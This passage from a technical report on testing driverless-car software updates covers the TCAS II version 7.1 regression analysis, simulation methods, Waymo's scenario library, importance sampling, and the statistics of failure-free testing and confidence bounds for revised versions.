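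Other organisations then checked the work with their own simulators and traffic models, and reviewers of the proposed code found a few significant logical errors. MIT Lincoln Laboratory, a US research centre, found that one part of the repair reduced safety when both crews obeyed the system's instructions. Chludzinski (2009), in *Evaluation of TCAS II Version 7.1 Using the FAA Fast-Time Encounter Generator*, reports that the designers withdrew that part because it addressed a problem seen only in simulation and they did not want it to delay the rest.

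Version 7.1 also changed a spoken message from "Adjust vertical speed, adjust" to "Level off, level off". Version 7.0 had introduced the earlier wording to replace "Reduce climb", which some pilots took as an instruction to climb. Several European airlines then found that crews moved the wrong way in nearly 5% of cases when "Adjust vertical speed, adjust" was the first advisory. Chabert and Drévillon note that better training reduced these mistakes but could not prevent them all.

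Chludzinski compared versions 7.0 and 7.1 on about 8.4 million simulated encounters. The simulator's operators had timed the manoeuvres to be as hard as possible for TCAS. A near-collision here means the aircraft passed within 100 feet of each other vertically.

| Encounter | Near-collisions removed by 7.1 | Near-collisions introduced by 7.1 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Both aircraft have TCAS, one crew ignores it | 648 | 40 |
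| Only one aircraft has TCAS | 223 | 18 |
| Both aircraft have TCAS, both crews obey | 0 | 23 |

The last column counts regressions, the equivalent of negative flips in a classifier. Chabert had found no near-collisions caused by the revised repair in two traffic models, but the harsher tests found some. Most of the 23 in the bottom row involved an aircraft climbing or descending at 5,000 feet per minute, and 21 involved a rare combination of equipment. Chludzinski judged them undesirable but no cause for alarm.

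Whether the repair reduces risk overall depends on how often crews ignore TCAS advisories. Zeitlin and colleagues compared the risk of near-collisions that the repair would prevent with the risk of those it would cause. If crews obeyed more than about 99% of advisories, the repair would do more harm than good. At realistic rates of disobedience, keeping the old version was about seven times as risky as changing it. Chabert and Drévillon assumed in their model of European traffic that crews fail to respond to 20% of advisories.

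The improvement was small in ordinary traffic. Espindle and colleagues simulated 500,000 encounters that resembled US air traffic. When one crew did not respond, version 7.0 left 9.85% of the near-collision risk that would exist without TCAS, and version 7.1 left 9.61%. European analysts found that the reversal repair cut the remaining risk from 15.9% to 7.2% in a set of encounters designed around the fault. Testing only on average traffic would barely have shown the repair's effect, while testing only on the fault would have greatly overstated how much it improved overall safety.

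The standards bodies agreed on version 7.1 in March 2008, according to SKYbrary's *TCAS II version 7.1*, an entry in an online aviation safety reference. *Commission Regulation (EU) No 1332/2011* (2011) required it in new aircraft from 1 March 2012 and in older ones from 1 December 2015. The later deadline came more than 13 years after Überlingen and almost 16 after analysts had predicted the fault. Designing, checking and agreeing on the change took about half of those 16 years, and getting it into aircraft took the rest. A company that owns its whole driverless fleet can install an update much faster, but it would still need time for the kind of independent testing that found errors in the TCAS repair.

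## How a candidate version is tested in simulation

Tests built from one incident cover only the fault behind it, so engineers also run the candidate version through thousands of other simulated situations to look for regressions. What they can learn depends on how the simulated world responds when the new version drives differently from the old one.

### Three kinds of simulated world

The simplest method is to replay the log of a real trip. The simulation takes the sensor data and the movements of other road users that a car recorded, and produces the candidate version's decisions and the path it would have taken. The other road users only repeat their recorded movements, so a car behind may run into a candidate that brakes earlier than the recorded car did, as in Waymo's simulated takeover near the crossing. Replay can also let a risky merge pass the test. If a van driver slowed down on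 the real trip because the old version was signalling, the replayed van slows down even if the new version signals too late.

In the second kind of simulation, other road users react. It takes a map, a starting position for everyone and a model of how people drive, and produces everyone's movements, including any collisions. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I*, built such traffic from recordings of human driving. Each simulated driver has a small chance of briefly overlooking a nearby vehicle, and the researchers tuned these lapses until the simulated crashes resembled real ones. In *Part II* (2026), the simulated drivers had 2.93 crashes per million miles, compared with 3.00 for real drivers in Michigan.

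Models of other drivers typically fail by driving better than people do. If the simulated drivers behind always notice brake lights in time, a version that brakes needlessly will look safe. Many reactive simulators also skip perception and give the driving software the location of every object, as in Liu and colleagues' work. Such a simulator cannot reproduce a perception error like the misread sign at the roadworks.

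Generated environments supply the missing images. They use a world model, which *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026) defines as a model that predicts the next observation from past observations and the car's actions. The model takes recent camera images and the car's planned movement, often with a map and the positions of other vehicles. It produces new camera images and sometimes readings from lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light. In *HelloWorld* (2026), for example, the model generates the view from the new path when the car leaves the recorded one. Carmakers have begun to use this method. *Xiaomi Auto World Model 2.0* (2026) describes feeding generated images to Xiaomi's own driving software.

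Generated environments can drift further and further from anything a real car recorded, because the driving software acts on generated images and the world model builds the next images on its own earlier output. *ZYT-World* (2026) warns that a mismatch between generated and real camera images can look like a perception error. For example, if the generator blurs a temporary sign, engineers may blame the sign-reading software. *Point as Skeleton* (2026) points out that some world models also give engineers less direct control over individual road users. *Apollo World* (2026) addresses this by first simulating how road users respond to the car and to one another, then generating the camera and lidar data from the result.

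### A library of scenarios or a sample of real driving

Engineers must also decide which situations to simulate. They can build a library of chosen scenarios or sample situations in proportion to the operational profile, which is how often each kind of situation occurs in real use. Only the second method, called simulated deployment, directly estimates the failure rate in use.

Suppose a library contains 500 scenes with temporary signs and 500 in which another car cuts in. The candidate version fails 1% of the sign scenes and one in 100,000 of the cut-ins, so it fails about five of the 1,000 tests. To turn this into a failure rate, the engineers need to know how often each situation occurs:

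failure rate = sum over situations of (how often the situation occurs × chance of failure in it)

If the taxi meets a temporary sign every 5,000 miles and a cut-in every 100 miles, it will fail about 2.1 times per million miles. In a city with ten times as many roadworks, it will fail about 20 times per million miles, but its score on the library will be the same.

Waymo (2020) described two ways to run a simulated deployment. One runs the new software on recordings of past driving, with models of how other road users would have responded. It is fast enough for individual developers to use. The other, which Schwall and colleagues used in Phoenix, simulates only what follows a test driver's takeover. It is slower, but more credible because almost all of the driving is real. Waymo uses both to estimate collision rates and to check whether the car completes its trips and obeys traffic rules.

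Liu and colleagues tested Autoware, an open-source driving system, with both a library and a simulated deployment. The library covered 14 basic skills, and Autoware failed a skill if it collided in any test of that skill. It passed six. It collided in 79% of tests in which a pedestrian crossed away from a crosswalk, but in fewer than 3% of unprotected left turns. These results showed the developers which skills to work on first.

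The researchers then simulated about 3,500 laps of an urban circuit with dense traffic and estimated 3.01 crashes per thousand miles, about 1,000 times the human rate. The laps also exposed a fault that nobody had thought to test for. If another car edged into a small roundabout at a particular position, Autoware replanned its path and then froze. Because this happened only in some merges, a library with a few merging scenes could easily have missed the fault. Autoware's developers fixed it after the researchers reported it.

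### Waymo's collision avoidance testing

Waymo has the best-documented scenario library. In *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System*, Kusano, Beatty and colleagues describe how the company uses it to test its driving system in situations where someone else does something surprising and the car must brake or swerve. Waymo released the paper in December 2022, and the engineering society SAE published it in April 2026.

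The scenarios come from human crash records, Waymo's own driving, and experts who work through the combinations of roads, road users and manoeuvres that the car's ODD allows. Waymo stages most of them on a closed track, records the sensor data, and reruns them in simulation with each new version. Engineers can alter the recording, for instance by making the other car arrive sooner, so the drivers on the track never have to come dangerously close. When a scene is too dangerous to stage, they build it entirely in software.

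When Waymo prepared to run driverless taxis in San Francisco and central Phoenix, it began with its library of test scenes from suburban Chandler, Arizona. It dropped the roundabout scenes, since the new areas had no roundabouts, and looked for situations that were more common there. Crowds of more than 20 pedestrians were 50 times as common in San Francisco, so engineers added scenes in which someone steps out of a crowd into the car's path. They also added one in which a person jumps from the back of a double-parked lorry.

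Waymo compares the car's results with those of a simulated human driver called NIEON, which stands for "non-impaired, with eyes on the conflict". NIEON is never drunk, tired or distracted, and its reaction time comes from data on real drivers who were watching the road. For each scene, Waymo simulates NIEON braking, swerving left and swerving right, and keeps the best outcome. A real driver would have to choose one in an instant, so the standard is higher than ordinary human driving. Waymo leaves out most scenes in which NIEON would easily avoid a collision or could not avoid one, because they would not separate good driving from bad.

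Engineers group the scenarios by the type of conflict and the other road user involved. In each group they count collisions and serious injury events, which are collisions with an estimated risk of serious injury above a threshold. The threshold is 5% for collisions between vehicles, 10% for most pedestrians and cyclists, and 1.5% for children on foot. The car must do at least as well as NIEON on both counts in every group, so good results with turning cars cannot make up for poor results with pedestrians. It must also do at least as well across all vehicles combined and across all pedestrians and cyclists combined.

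The test for San Francisco and Phoenix had more than 13,000 scenarios in 35 groups, and the car met the standard. Kusano and colleagues do not give the scores for each group, so outsiders cannot tell by how much it passed. They also reviewed 419 simulated collisions from road testing in which another road user had caused the conflict, and found that the test's scenario library did not cover 106 of them, about a quarter. Nearly half of these 106 involved vehicles leaving parking spaces or driveways in ways the engineers had not anticipated. Waymo added the missing scenarios, but the size of the gap shows why the company also relies on simulated deployments.

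In *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System*, Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues (2026) give more detailed results for a smaller test that Waymo (2022) first announced in September 2022. They reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers around Chandler and put the Waymo car in place of the driver who had to respond. Waymo's software avoided a collision in 12 of the 16 conflicts, and NIEON in 10. The software reduced the risk of serious injury by 93%, and NIEON by 84%. A difference of two crashes is too small to prove much, although the software had the lower injury risk in every case.

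These results describe software that is now several years old, and Waymo has since improved the reference driver too. In June 2026, Waymo (2026) introduced ReD, which is based on *Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers* (Schumann, Engström and colleagues, 2026). NIEON mainly models when a person would react, while ReD also models how a driver revises a guess about what others intend, chooses a manoeuvre, and slows down early to avoid danger. ReD needs no human annotation, so Waymo could use it on thousands of scenarios.

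### Running the old and new versions side by side

A version can meet the human standard and still be worse than the one it replaces. To find out, engineers run both versions on the same scenarios, with the same starting positions and the same random settings for other road users. Suppose the taxi company does this with 10,000 scenarios:

| | New version passes | New version fails |
|---|---:|---:|
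| Old version passes | 9,900 | 22 |
| Old version fails | 38 | 40 |

The new version fails 62 scenarios, modestly fewer than the old version's 78, but 22 of those 62 are ones the old version passed. If 18 of those 22 involve hard braking behind delivery vans, engineers who review them can identify that as the regression.

Pairing also makes it easier to tell a real difference from luck. The 9,940 scenarios in which both versions had the same result don't show which is better, so the engineers look only at the other 60. If the versions were equally good, each of these 60 would be equally likely to favor either one, and a split at least as uneven as 38 to 22 would happen about 5% of the time. If the company had instead tested each version on its own random set of 10,000 scenarios, a gap as large as 78 to 62 would arise by chance nearly one time in five.

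The new version could still fail more often per mile, even though it fails fewer tests, if delivery vans are much more common than temporary signs. The engineers therefore have to weight the 38 repairs and the 22 regressions by the operational profile, and consider how badly each failure could hurt someone.

A simulator may not give the same result twice, so some differences between the versions are only noise. Kusano and colleagues ran the same software through their test about ten times. The number of collisions in a group of scenarios usually changed by no more than 1.5% of the group's size. An average group has about 370 scenarios, so a change of five collisions could be noise. Engineers can check by rerunning the scenarios whose results changed.

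A repeatable change in simulation results still needs interpretation. Kusano and colleagues describe a candidate version that had more simulated collisions than the previous release in one group of scenes with crossing pedestrians. The old version braked lightly and passed close to the pedestrian, while the new one braked earlier and harder. Waymo considered the new behavior more cautious and made no changes, since the car still met the standard.

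The new version had only one more collision than NIEON. NIEON takes over from the car's own driving when the conflict begins, so the earlier braking changed this benchmark's results as well. Only the direct comparison with the old version showed how much the driving had changed.

### Making rare failures frequent enough to count

A simulated deployment spends most of its time on uneventful driving. If a car fails once in several hundred thousand miles, engineers may have to simulate many millions of miles to see enough failures to estimate the rate. Importance sampling reduces the work by making dangerous situations more common in the simulator and then correcting for having done so. Let P(x) be the probability of situation x in real traffic and q(x) its probability in the simulator. After n runs, the estimate is:

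failure rate = (1 ÷ n) × sum over failed runs of P(x) ÷ q(x)

The fraction P(x) ÷ q(x) is the weight of a failure. Suppose a worker steps into the taxi's lane on one in 10,000 trips past roadworks, and the taxi hits the worker in 2% of those cases. The true rate is two collisions per million trips, so an ordinary simulation would need about 50 million runs to produce 100 collisions. The engineers instead make the worker step out in half of all runs. In 10,000 runs, the worker steps out 5,000 times and the taxi collides 100 times. Each collision has a weight of 0.0001 ÷ 0.5, or 0.0002, so the estimate is 100 × 0.0002 ÷ 10,000, or two per million, from one five-thousandth as many runs.

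This works only if the engineers know which situations lead to collisions. Suppose the taxi also has a collision on one in a million trips when the worker stays put, perhaps because it brakes for a van. The true rate is then three per million. The 10,000 runs will almost certainly contain no such collision, so the estimate will miss a third of the risk. If one does occur, its weight of about 2 will raise the estimate to about 200 per million. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) calls this problem under-coverage: when the altered simulation rarely produces an important kind of failure, the weights become huge and the estimate unstable.

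For years, engineers could use importance sampling only in short scenes with a few vehicles, because longer scenes have too many ways for trouble to start. *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, *Nature*, March 2023) describes training a neural network to select when one of the surrounding simulated drivers would do something dangerous, such as cutting in, while most drove normally. To help the network learn, the researchers discarded the more than 99% of time steps in which nothing critical was happening.

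On a simulated two-lane highway, the tested car crashed about once in 310 tests in this hostile traffic, compared with once in six million in normal traffic. After weighting, tests in the two kinds of traffic gave matching crash rates. Reaching a set precision took 190 million tests in normal traffic and 91,000 in hostile traffic, about 2,100 times fewer. Across their experiments, Feng and colleagues claimed a speed-up of 1,000 to 100,000 times. These figures exclude the work of training the hostile traffic. The researchers also found that a more obvious way of training it made the car look safer than it was.

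The October 2026 study by Liu and colleagues, from the same research group, is the closest successor. At each moment, their simulator identifies the nearby vehicle most likely to cause a crash, based on how often people make each manoeuvre and how dangerous it would be. It then makes that vehicle's dangerous manoeuvres more frequent. The method now covers a whole urban circuit with traffic lights and roundabouts. But Autoware, the system tested, crashed about once every 330 miles, so ordinary simulation would also have found plenty of crashes. The method will matter most for cars that rarely crash, which the study did not test.

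In *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026) tested commercial planning software for a driverless lorry. They simulated a car cutting in front of the lorry and added errors to the lorry's estimate of the car's position. In 2,000 runs with random errors, the lorry never collided, whereas a simple driving model often used in research collided in 40% of runs.

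The researchers then tried two programs that learn which errors cause collisions. One produced a collision in 95% of its 300 runs, but mostly by repeating the same unlikely pattern of errors. The other produced nine collisions in 300 runs, but these were more varied and more likely to happen in reality. In four of the nine, the lorry could not have stopped in time even with full braking, but the planner should have avoided the other five. Warner and colleagues did not estimate how often the lorry would crash on the road, so their method is useful for finding faults but cannot replace a simulated deployment.

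Companies already use similar techniques. Practitioners consulted for *From Research to Practice* (2026) said the main limit was the number of things that can vary in a scene. Kusano and colleagues say a search that adapts to the software also makes releases hard to compare, because it finds different scenarios for each version. Waymo therefore uses a fixed library of scenarios for such comparisons.

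## How much failure-free testing is enough

A version that completes a test without failing may be safe, or it may be unsafe and have passed by chance. The longer the test, the less likely an unsafe version is to pass.

Suppose the taxi company wants to claim that its retrained version misreads no more than one temporary sign in 1,000. Each sign is one demand. If the chance of failure on a demand is p, the version reads one sign correctly with probability 1 − p, and n signs in a row with probability (1 − p)^n. A version at the limit, with p = 0.001, would read 1,000 signs in a row correctly 37% of the time, so a clean run of that length is weak evidence for the claim.

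The company therefore chooses a confidence level, C, and makes the test long enough that a version at the limit would pass with a probability of only 1 − C:

(1 − p)^n = 1 − C

Taking logarithms gives the number of demands:

n = ln(1 − C) ÷ ln(1 − p)

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is about −p, and ln(0.05) is about −3, so n is about 3/p at 95% confidence. For one failure in 1,000, this gives 3,000 signs (2,995 by the exact formula). If the taxis meet a temporary sign every 5,000 miles, they would need to drive 15 million miles to see that many, which is a good reason to do most of the test in simulation. At 99% confidence, the company needs about 4.6/p signs (4,603 by the exact formula).

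Confidence of 95% means that a version worse than the limit would have had less than a 5% chance of passing. The chance that this version is good enough need not be 95%, because it also depends on how likely the version was to be good before the test, which the formula leaves out.

### From signs to miles

In *Driving to Safety* (2016), a report from the American research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock applied the formula to whole cars by treating each mile as a demand. The United States had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars have a death rate no higher than this, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

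That is the easiest claim to support, because it assumes a perfect record. Kalra and Paddock also worked out the distances for two harder claims, and did the same for injuries and crashes:

| Claim, at 95% confidence | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Rate no higher than this, after no failures | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
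| Rate known to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Rate shown to be lower than the human one, if it is truly 20% lower | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

Estimating a failure rate takes so many miles because enough failures have to occur first. A random count varies by roughly its square root, so the count must reach (1.96 ÷ 0.2)², or about 96, for the estimate to be within 20% of the true rate with 95% confidence. At the death rate of human drivers, 96 deaths take 8.8 billion miles.

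For the comparison, let H be the human rate and λ the car's lower rate:

n = λ × ((1.645 + 0.842) ÷ (H − λ))²

In the formula, 1.645 sets the confidence level at 95%, and 0.842 sets an 80% chance of detecting the advantage of a car that really is 20% safer. Without the 0.842, the required distance falls to 5 billion miles, but the test would miss that advantage half the time. The formula divides by the square of the gap between the two rates, so a car only 5% safer than human drivers would need 215 billion miles.

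Fleets have grown much larger since 2016. Waymo was driving two million miles a week in October 2025. At that rate, a fleet would cover 275 million miles in about two years and eight months, and the 161 million needed to compare injuries in about a year and a half. The 11 billion would still take a century. These times assume that one version does all the driving and that earlier versions' miles do not count.

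Kalra and Paddock chose their assumptions to keep the required test distances short. They treated human drivers' rates as exactly known, although many crashes go unreported and the death rate had fallen from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994. Their benchmark covers all US driving, so a taxi confined to one city needs a different one.

### What the formula assumes

Bishop and Povyakalo (2016), in *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand*, list the conditions that IEC 61508, the general international standard for safety-related electronics, attaches to this kind of test:

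- The tests follow the operational profile.
- The result of one test does not affect the chance of failure in another.
- The testers notice every failure.
- There are more than 100 tests, and none fails.

The formula also holds only if the chance of failure stays constant, so neither the system nor its surroundings may change during the test. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, Jones (2025) quotes Lorenzo Strigini, a software reliability researcher, making the same point about RAND's argument. Finally, the company must fix the length of the test in advance and must not choose the best of several attempts.

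Small violations of the test's assumptions can weaken its result. For example, if testers notice only half of all failures, 3,000 apparently failure-free demands support an upper limit on the failure rate of one in 500 demands instead of one in 1,000.

A rule requiring a version to run for thirty days without an incident meets none of these conditions by itself. The table shows what thirty incident-free days would rule out, at 95% confidence, if the taxis encounter one temporary sign every 5,000 miles.

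| What the cars did for thirty days | Miles | Failure rates ruled out | Signs met | Misreading rates ruled out |
|---|---:|---|---:|---|
| Stayed in the depot | 0 | none | 0 | none |
| Ten taxis drove 150 miles a day each | 45,000 | above 1 in 15,000 miles | 9 | above 28% |
| A hundred cars drove nonstop at 25 mph | 1.8 million | above 1 in 600,000 miles | 360 | above 0.8% |

The hundred cars would have driven far enough to support a claim about reported crashes, but less than 1% of the distance needed to support one about deaths. The ten taxis could be misreading a quarter of all temporary signs.

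Bishop and Povyakalo calculated how much a wrong profile can raise the limit on a system's failure rate. In their example, a system passes 3,000 tests spread over five kinds of demand, which supports a limit of about one failure in 1,000 demands if real use has the same mix. One kind is so rare in the plan that it receives only six tests, and six passes cannot rule out a failure rate of 39% on that kind. If it makes up 10.2% of real use instead of 0.2%, the limit for the whole system rises to 0.102 × 0.39, or about 40 failures in 1,000.

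The remedy requires fairly little extra testing if the testers think of it in advance. With 300 extra tests of the rare demand, the limit rises only to 2.2 in 1,000. With 300 extra tests of every kind of demand, it stays at one in 1,000 even if the share of any one kind is ten percentage points higher than planned.

### After a failure

Suppose the version misreads a sign partway through its 3,000. The engineers fix the fault, and the company must decide how much more testing to require.

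After a failure and repair, the test team could restart the count of failure-free demands from zero. *Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software* (Littlewood and Wright, 1997) describes a nuclear regulator who considered this cautious, because it gives no credit for the demands handled before the failure. But it also ignores the failure itself, and a failure on the tenth demand suggests that the system is poor and may have more faults like the one just repaired.

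The company could instead let the count continue towards a larger target. A version at the limit should then have only a 5% chance of failing at most once in n demands:

(1 − p)^n + n × p × (1 − p)^(n − 1) = 0.05

The left side adds the chance of no failure to the chance of exactly one. For small p the solution is about 4.7/p, so when p is 1 in 1,000 the target rises from about 3,000 signs to about 4,740. Littlewood and Wright used 99% confidence in their example, where one failure raises the target from 4,602 demands to 6,635.

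If the failure came on sign 500, the version would need about 4,240 more signs, far more than a restart would require. If it came on sign 2,500, about 2,240 more would be enough. Requiring so few after a late failure is hard to defend, because the repaired version would have done less than half of the driving that supports the claim.

Littlewood and Wright prefer a stricter rule, which states the target as a chance of getting through a certain number of future demands. A confidence limit says nothing about how bad the system might be in the unlucky 5% of cases, while a prediction has to take them into account. For an assessor with no prior knowledge, who considers every value of p equally likely, the prediction after n correct demands is simple:

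chance that the next m demands are all correct = (n + 1) ÷ (n + m + 1)

After 3,000 signs without an error, the chance of another 3,000 without one is about 50%. In one of Littlewood and Wright's examples, the system must have a 99% chance of handling the next 46 demands correctly. That requires handling 4,602 demands without a failure. If one fails, the total required rises to 9,229. Even if the failure comes on the last demand of the first test, the repaired system must handle another 4,627, so under this rule a repaired version must always pass a longer test than the original.

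All these calculations assume that the repair leaves the chance of failure unchanged. This is pessimistic if the repair works, but optimistic if it causes a regression. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) points out that there is no limit to how much worse a bad repair can make a system, and that the only apparent way to gain confidence in a repair is to run the software for a long time and see no failures caused by the repair.

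A company that keeps restarting the same test will eventually pass by luck. Suppose ten candidate versions in a row are exactly at the unsafe limit, and each has a 5% chance of passing. The chance that all ten fail is 0.95^10, or about 60%, so the chance that at least one passes is about 40%. The company would then release that version with a certificate stating 95% confidence.

Most of this danger comes from versions close to the limit. A version that fails twice as often as the limit allows has only a 0.25% chance of passing, and the chance that at least one of ten such versions passes is about 2.5%. If ten versions are right at the limit, each test would have to cover about 5,300 signs to keep the chance that any of them passes at 5%. An assessor can make that correction only if the company discloses every attempt, including the failed ones.

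### Where testing runs out

No practical test is long enough to show that a system meets the strictest reliability targets. Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993) considers a system that may fail on no more than one in a billion ten-hour flights, or about once in ten billion hours. Testers would wait more than a million years, on average, for a single failure if they ran one copy, and 114 years if they ran 10,000 copies at once.

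Such targets are not excessive. Littlewood and Strigini cite the usual requirement for critical aircraft systems, which is at most one catastrophic failure per billion hours. If one such system meets this requirement on every aircraft in a fleet of 1,000, there is still about a 10% chance that it will fail catastrophically at least once in 30 years. Each aircraft has many critical systems, so the overall risk is higher.

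Developers have tried to shorten testing by plotting how the failure rate falls as they remove faults and extending the curve to the target. Butler and Finelli did this with data from an experimental program. The curve reached the target after 23 faults had been removed, but finding the last of them would take about 340,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini found the same diminishing returns in a command and control system, whose average time between failures became 3.7 times as long while total testing time grew almost twelvefold. Testing finds the faults that cause frequent failures early, and removing each later fault lowers the failure rate by less.

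Another shortcut is to have separate teams write several versions of a program and let the versions vote. If each of three versions fails on one input in a million, and they fail independently, two or more will fail together on about three inputs in a trillion. But when Knight and Leveson tested 27 separately written versions of one program, the versions failed together much more often than independence predicts. Butler and Finelli argue that testers also cannot establish independence at very low failure rates, since they would have to wait just as long to see shared failures.

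Littlewood and Strigini also considered evidence from outside the test, such as a good development method, which helps, but less than its users tend to assume. If a method has produced five ultra-reliable systems out of five, an assessor with no other knowledge should give the sixth a 6/7 chance of success, or about 86%. A long failure-free test raises the assessor's confidence, but still not to the level such systems need. To conclude that a system has an even chance of running for a million hours after testing it for only a thousand, an assessor must essentially believe the claim before the test begins.

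How much these limits matter for driverless cars depends on how safe the cars are claimed to be. At 25 mph, cars driven by people have about 2.7 deaths per ten million hours, just outside the range that Butler and Finelli call ultra-reliable (below one per ten million hours). A large fleet can slowly gather evidence about rates at that level. But a company that wants to show its cars are 100 times safer than human drivers faces much the same problem as an aircraft maker.

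### A target within reach at Sizewell B

Butler and Finelli allow one exception, for systems that rarely have to act and can be tested quickly. If a system receives ten inputs a second and testing runs at normal speed, meeting the billion-to-one target takes over a million years. If it receives one input a month and each takes a tenth of a second to test, meeting the target takes 16 days. They warn that systems with infrequent inputs usually need longer for each test.

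The primary protection system of Sizewell B, a nuclear power station in England, comes close to this exception. Its software shuts the reactor down when readings such as temperature or pressure leave the safe range. In *A conservative confidence bound for the probability of failure on demand*, Bishop and Povyakalo (2020) report that testers ran 5,000 simulated demands on the final version to support a claim of at most one failure per 1,000 demands at 99% confidence, for which the formula requires 4,603.

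Littlewood and Wright describe what is evidently the same system, without naming the station. The target could be so modest because the reactor had other defences, above all a simple secondary shutdown system that used no software. The company that owned the reactor had a simulator that everyone involved accepted as representative. To generate a demand, the testers first picked a type of event, such as a broken coolant pipe, according to how often it was expected to occur, and then details such as the size and position of the break.

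The other assumptions were also easier to meet for the reactor system than they are on the road. The system normally resets after each shutdown, so it has no memory of the previous demand and testers can run demands in quick succession. A taxi's situation at each moment depends on what came before. The reactor results are also easy to judge because every simulated event should cause a shutdown, whereas experts can disagree about whether a taxi should have braked.

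The testers could not test the complete installation because they had the hardware for only one component of the system. According to Tooley and Stokes (1992), in *Dynamic testing of the primary protection system [at Sizewell B]*, the plan was to use a representative set of equipment. The sources differ on how much depended on the result. Littlewood and Wright say that the owner volunteered the tests and that the licence rested on qualitative arguments, while Bishop and Povyakalo say that the regulator required the programme that included the tests. By 2020, similar tests were under way for Hinkley Point C, a newer British station.

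### Counting what the assessor already believes

RAND's formula leaves out anything learned before the test, so a car with a simple, well-verified emergency braking system needs as many miles as one without. Conservative Bayesian inference (CBI), which Salako and Muhammad used on the safety monitor's logs, takes such knowledge into account. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2019) applies CBI to RAND's problem for a car whose chance of failure stays constant.

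The assessor states a confidence θ that the car already meets a strict engineering goal, ε, which is lower than the limit p to be shown. The assessor also accepts that no car can do better than one death in 10¹⁵ miles, because of hardware failures such as a burst tyre. When no one has died, the least favourable belief that fits these two statements places the good car exactly at ε and the bad car just above p, where a bad car is hardest to expose. After n miles without a death:

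confidence = θ(1 − ε)^n ÷ [θ(1 − ε)^n + (1 − θ)(1 − p)^n]

Setting this equal to C and solving for n gives, for small rates:

n ≈ ln[C(1 − θ) ÷ ((1 − C)θ)] ÷ (p − ε)

Zhao and colleagues set the limit at the human death rate and the goal at a hundredth of it. They gave results for prior confidence of 10% and 90%, and the formula supplies the other two rows:

| Confidence before the test that the car is 100 times safer than people | Miles without a death for 95% confidence that it is at least as safe |
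|---:|---:|
| 10% | 476 million |
| 50% | 273 million |
| 90% | 69 million |
| 95% | 0 |

An assessor who starts with even odds that the system is safe enough needs almost exactly RAND's 275 million miles, although the two kinds of confidence mean different things. An assessor who starts at 90% needs fewer miles, but only because of that prior belief, and one who starts at 95% needs no testing at all. The assessor therefore has to justify the 90%. Zhao and colleagues suggest relying on safety subsystems that do not use machine learning and are simple enough to verify by conventional methods. That is reasonable for a subsystem that only has to stop the car safely, but harder to accept if it depends on learned perception to know when to stop.

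This method cannot support a claim stricter than the engineering goal, however long the car drives, because the assessor has stated no belief about rates below that goal. With 90% prior confidence, a single death would also raise the required mileage from 69 million miles to about 1.6 billion. The least favourable belief in that case is that a car meeting the goal causes one death in 10¹⁵ miles, so a death is strong evidence that this car does not meet it.

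### Tests that resemble one another

Simulation can produce 3,000 tests in an afternoon, but the tests may not be independent. Suppose engineers take 50 recorded encounters with temporary signs and make 60 variations of each by slightly changing the car's speed or the light. If the variations of one recording nearly always pass or fail together, the company has in effect run 50 tests. A result with no failures then rules out only misreading rates above 6%, whereas 3,000 independent tests would rule out rates above 0.1%. The effective number of tests will usually be somewhere between 50 and 3,000, depending on how similar the variations are.

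Road miles can have the same problem. If 200 taxis running the same software pass the same roadworks sign on the same day, they will probably all read it correctly or all misread it. Engineers can reduce the problem by drawing new situations independently from the operational profile. They can also count each recording or site as one test when they calculate confidence, which is cautious and easy to explain.

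A scenario library makes the calculation even harder, because its designers deliberately chose difficult situations. Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, argue that current practice gives no way to determine when such testing should stop or how much risk remains afterwards. Developers often measure coverage, the share of listed conditions they have tested. Like a score on a scenario library, full coverage leaves the failure rate unknown, because the conditions were chosen deliberately.

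Zhao and colleagues propose measuring the probability of failure per scenario, with scenarios drawn at random from real use. This would let engineers apply the methods that software testers developed for demands. The approach needs an operational profile for the whole ODD, but most published work on scenarios covers only particular types. It also needs a consistent way to divide a drive into scenarios. If one company counts a junction as one scenario and another as four, they will calculate different failure rates for the same car.

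They also question whether testing with hard scenarios is always the best way to make a car safer. A search for difficult cases may find many faults that would each cause a failure once in 5,000 years, while ordinary driving finds fewer faults that would each cause one every five years. If the failures are equally harmful, repairing one of the common faults does as much good as repairing a thousand of the rare ones. Their models show that neither method is better in every case.

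## Whether evidence from the old version counts for the new one

The calculations in the previous section apply to a version that doesn't change. Suppose the taxi company's old version had driven 69 million miles without a death when the engineers retrained its sign reader. The company could count all, some or none of those miles as evidence for the new version.

### Starting again from zero

Jackson and colleagues argue that none of the old evidence counts, because a failure-free run is a sample of how one system behaves and the retrained car is a different system. The standard IEC 61508 similarly restricts proven-in-use arguments, which treat a product's past service as evidence of its safety. According to Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021), in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety, from Generalised Claims of Improvement*, the standard accepts past service only from an identical system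 in identical conditions.

Under this rule, nobody has to judge how much a change matters, which is useful when the company making that judgement also wants to release the new version. The drawback is that frequent releases leave few miles per version. A fleet that drives two million miles a week and gets a new version every four weeks collects eight million miles per version. Driving those miles without a death would rule out only death rates above about 37 per 100 million miles (at 95% confidence), 34 times the human rate. No version would get near the 275 million miles without a death needed to show that it matches human drivers. The company could still make claims about injuries, because those need only 3.9 million miles without an injury, which the fleet drives in about two weeks.

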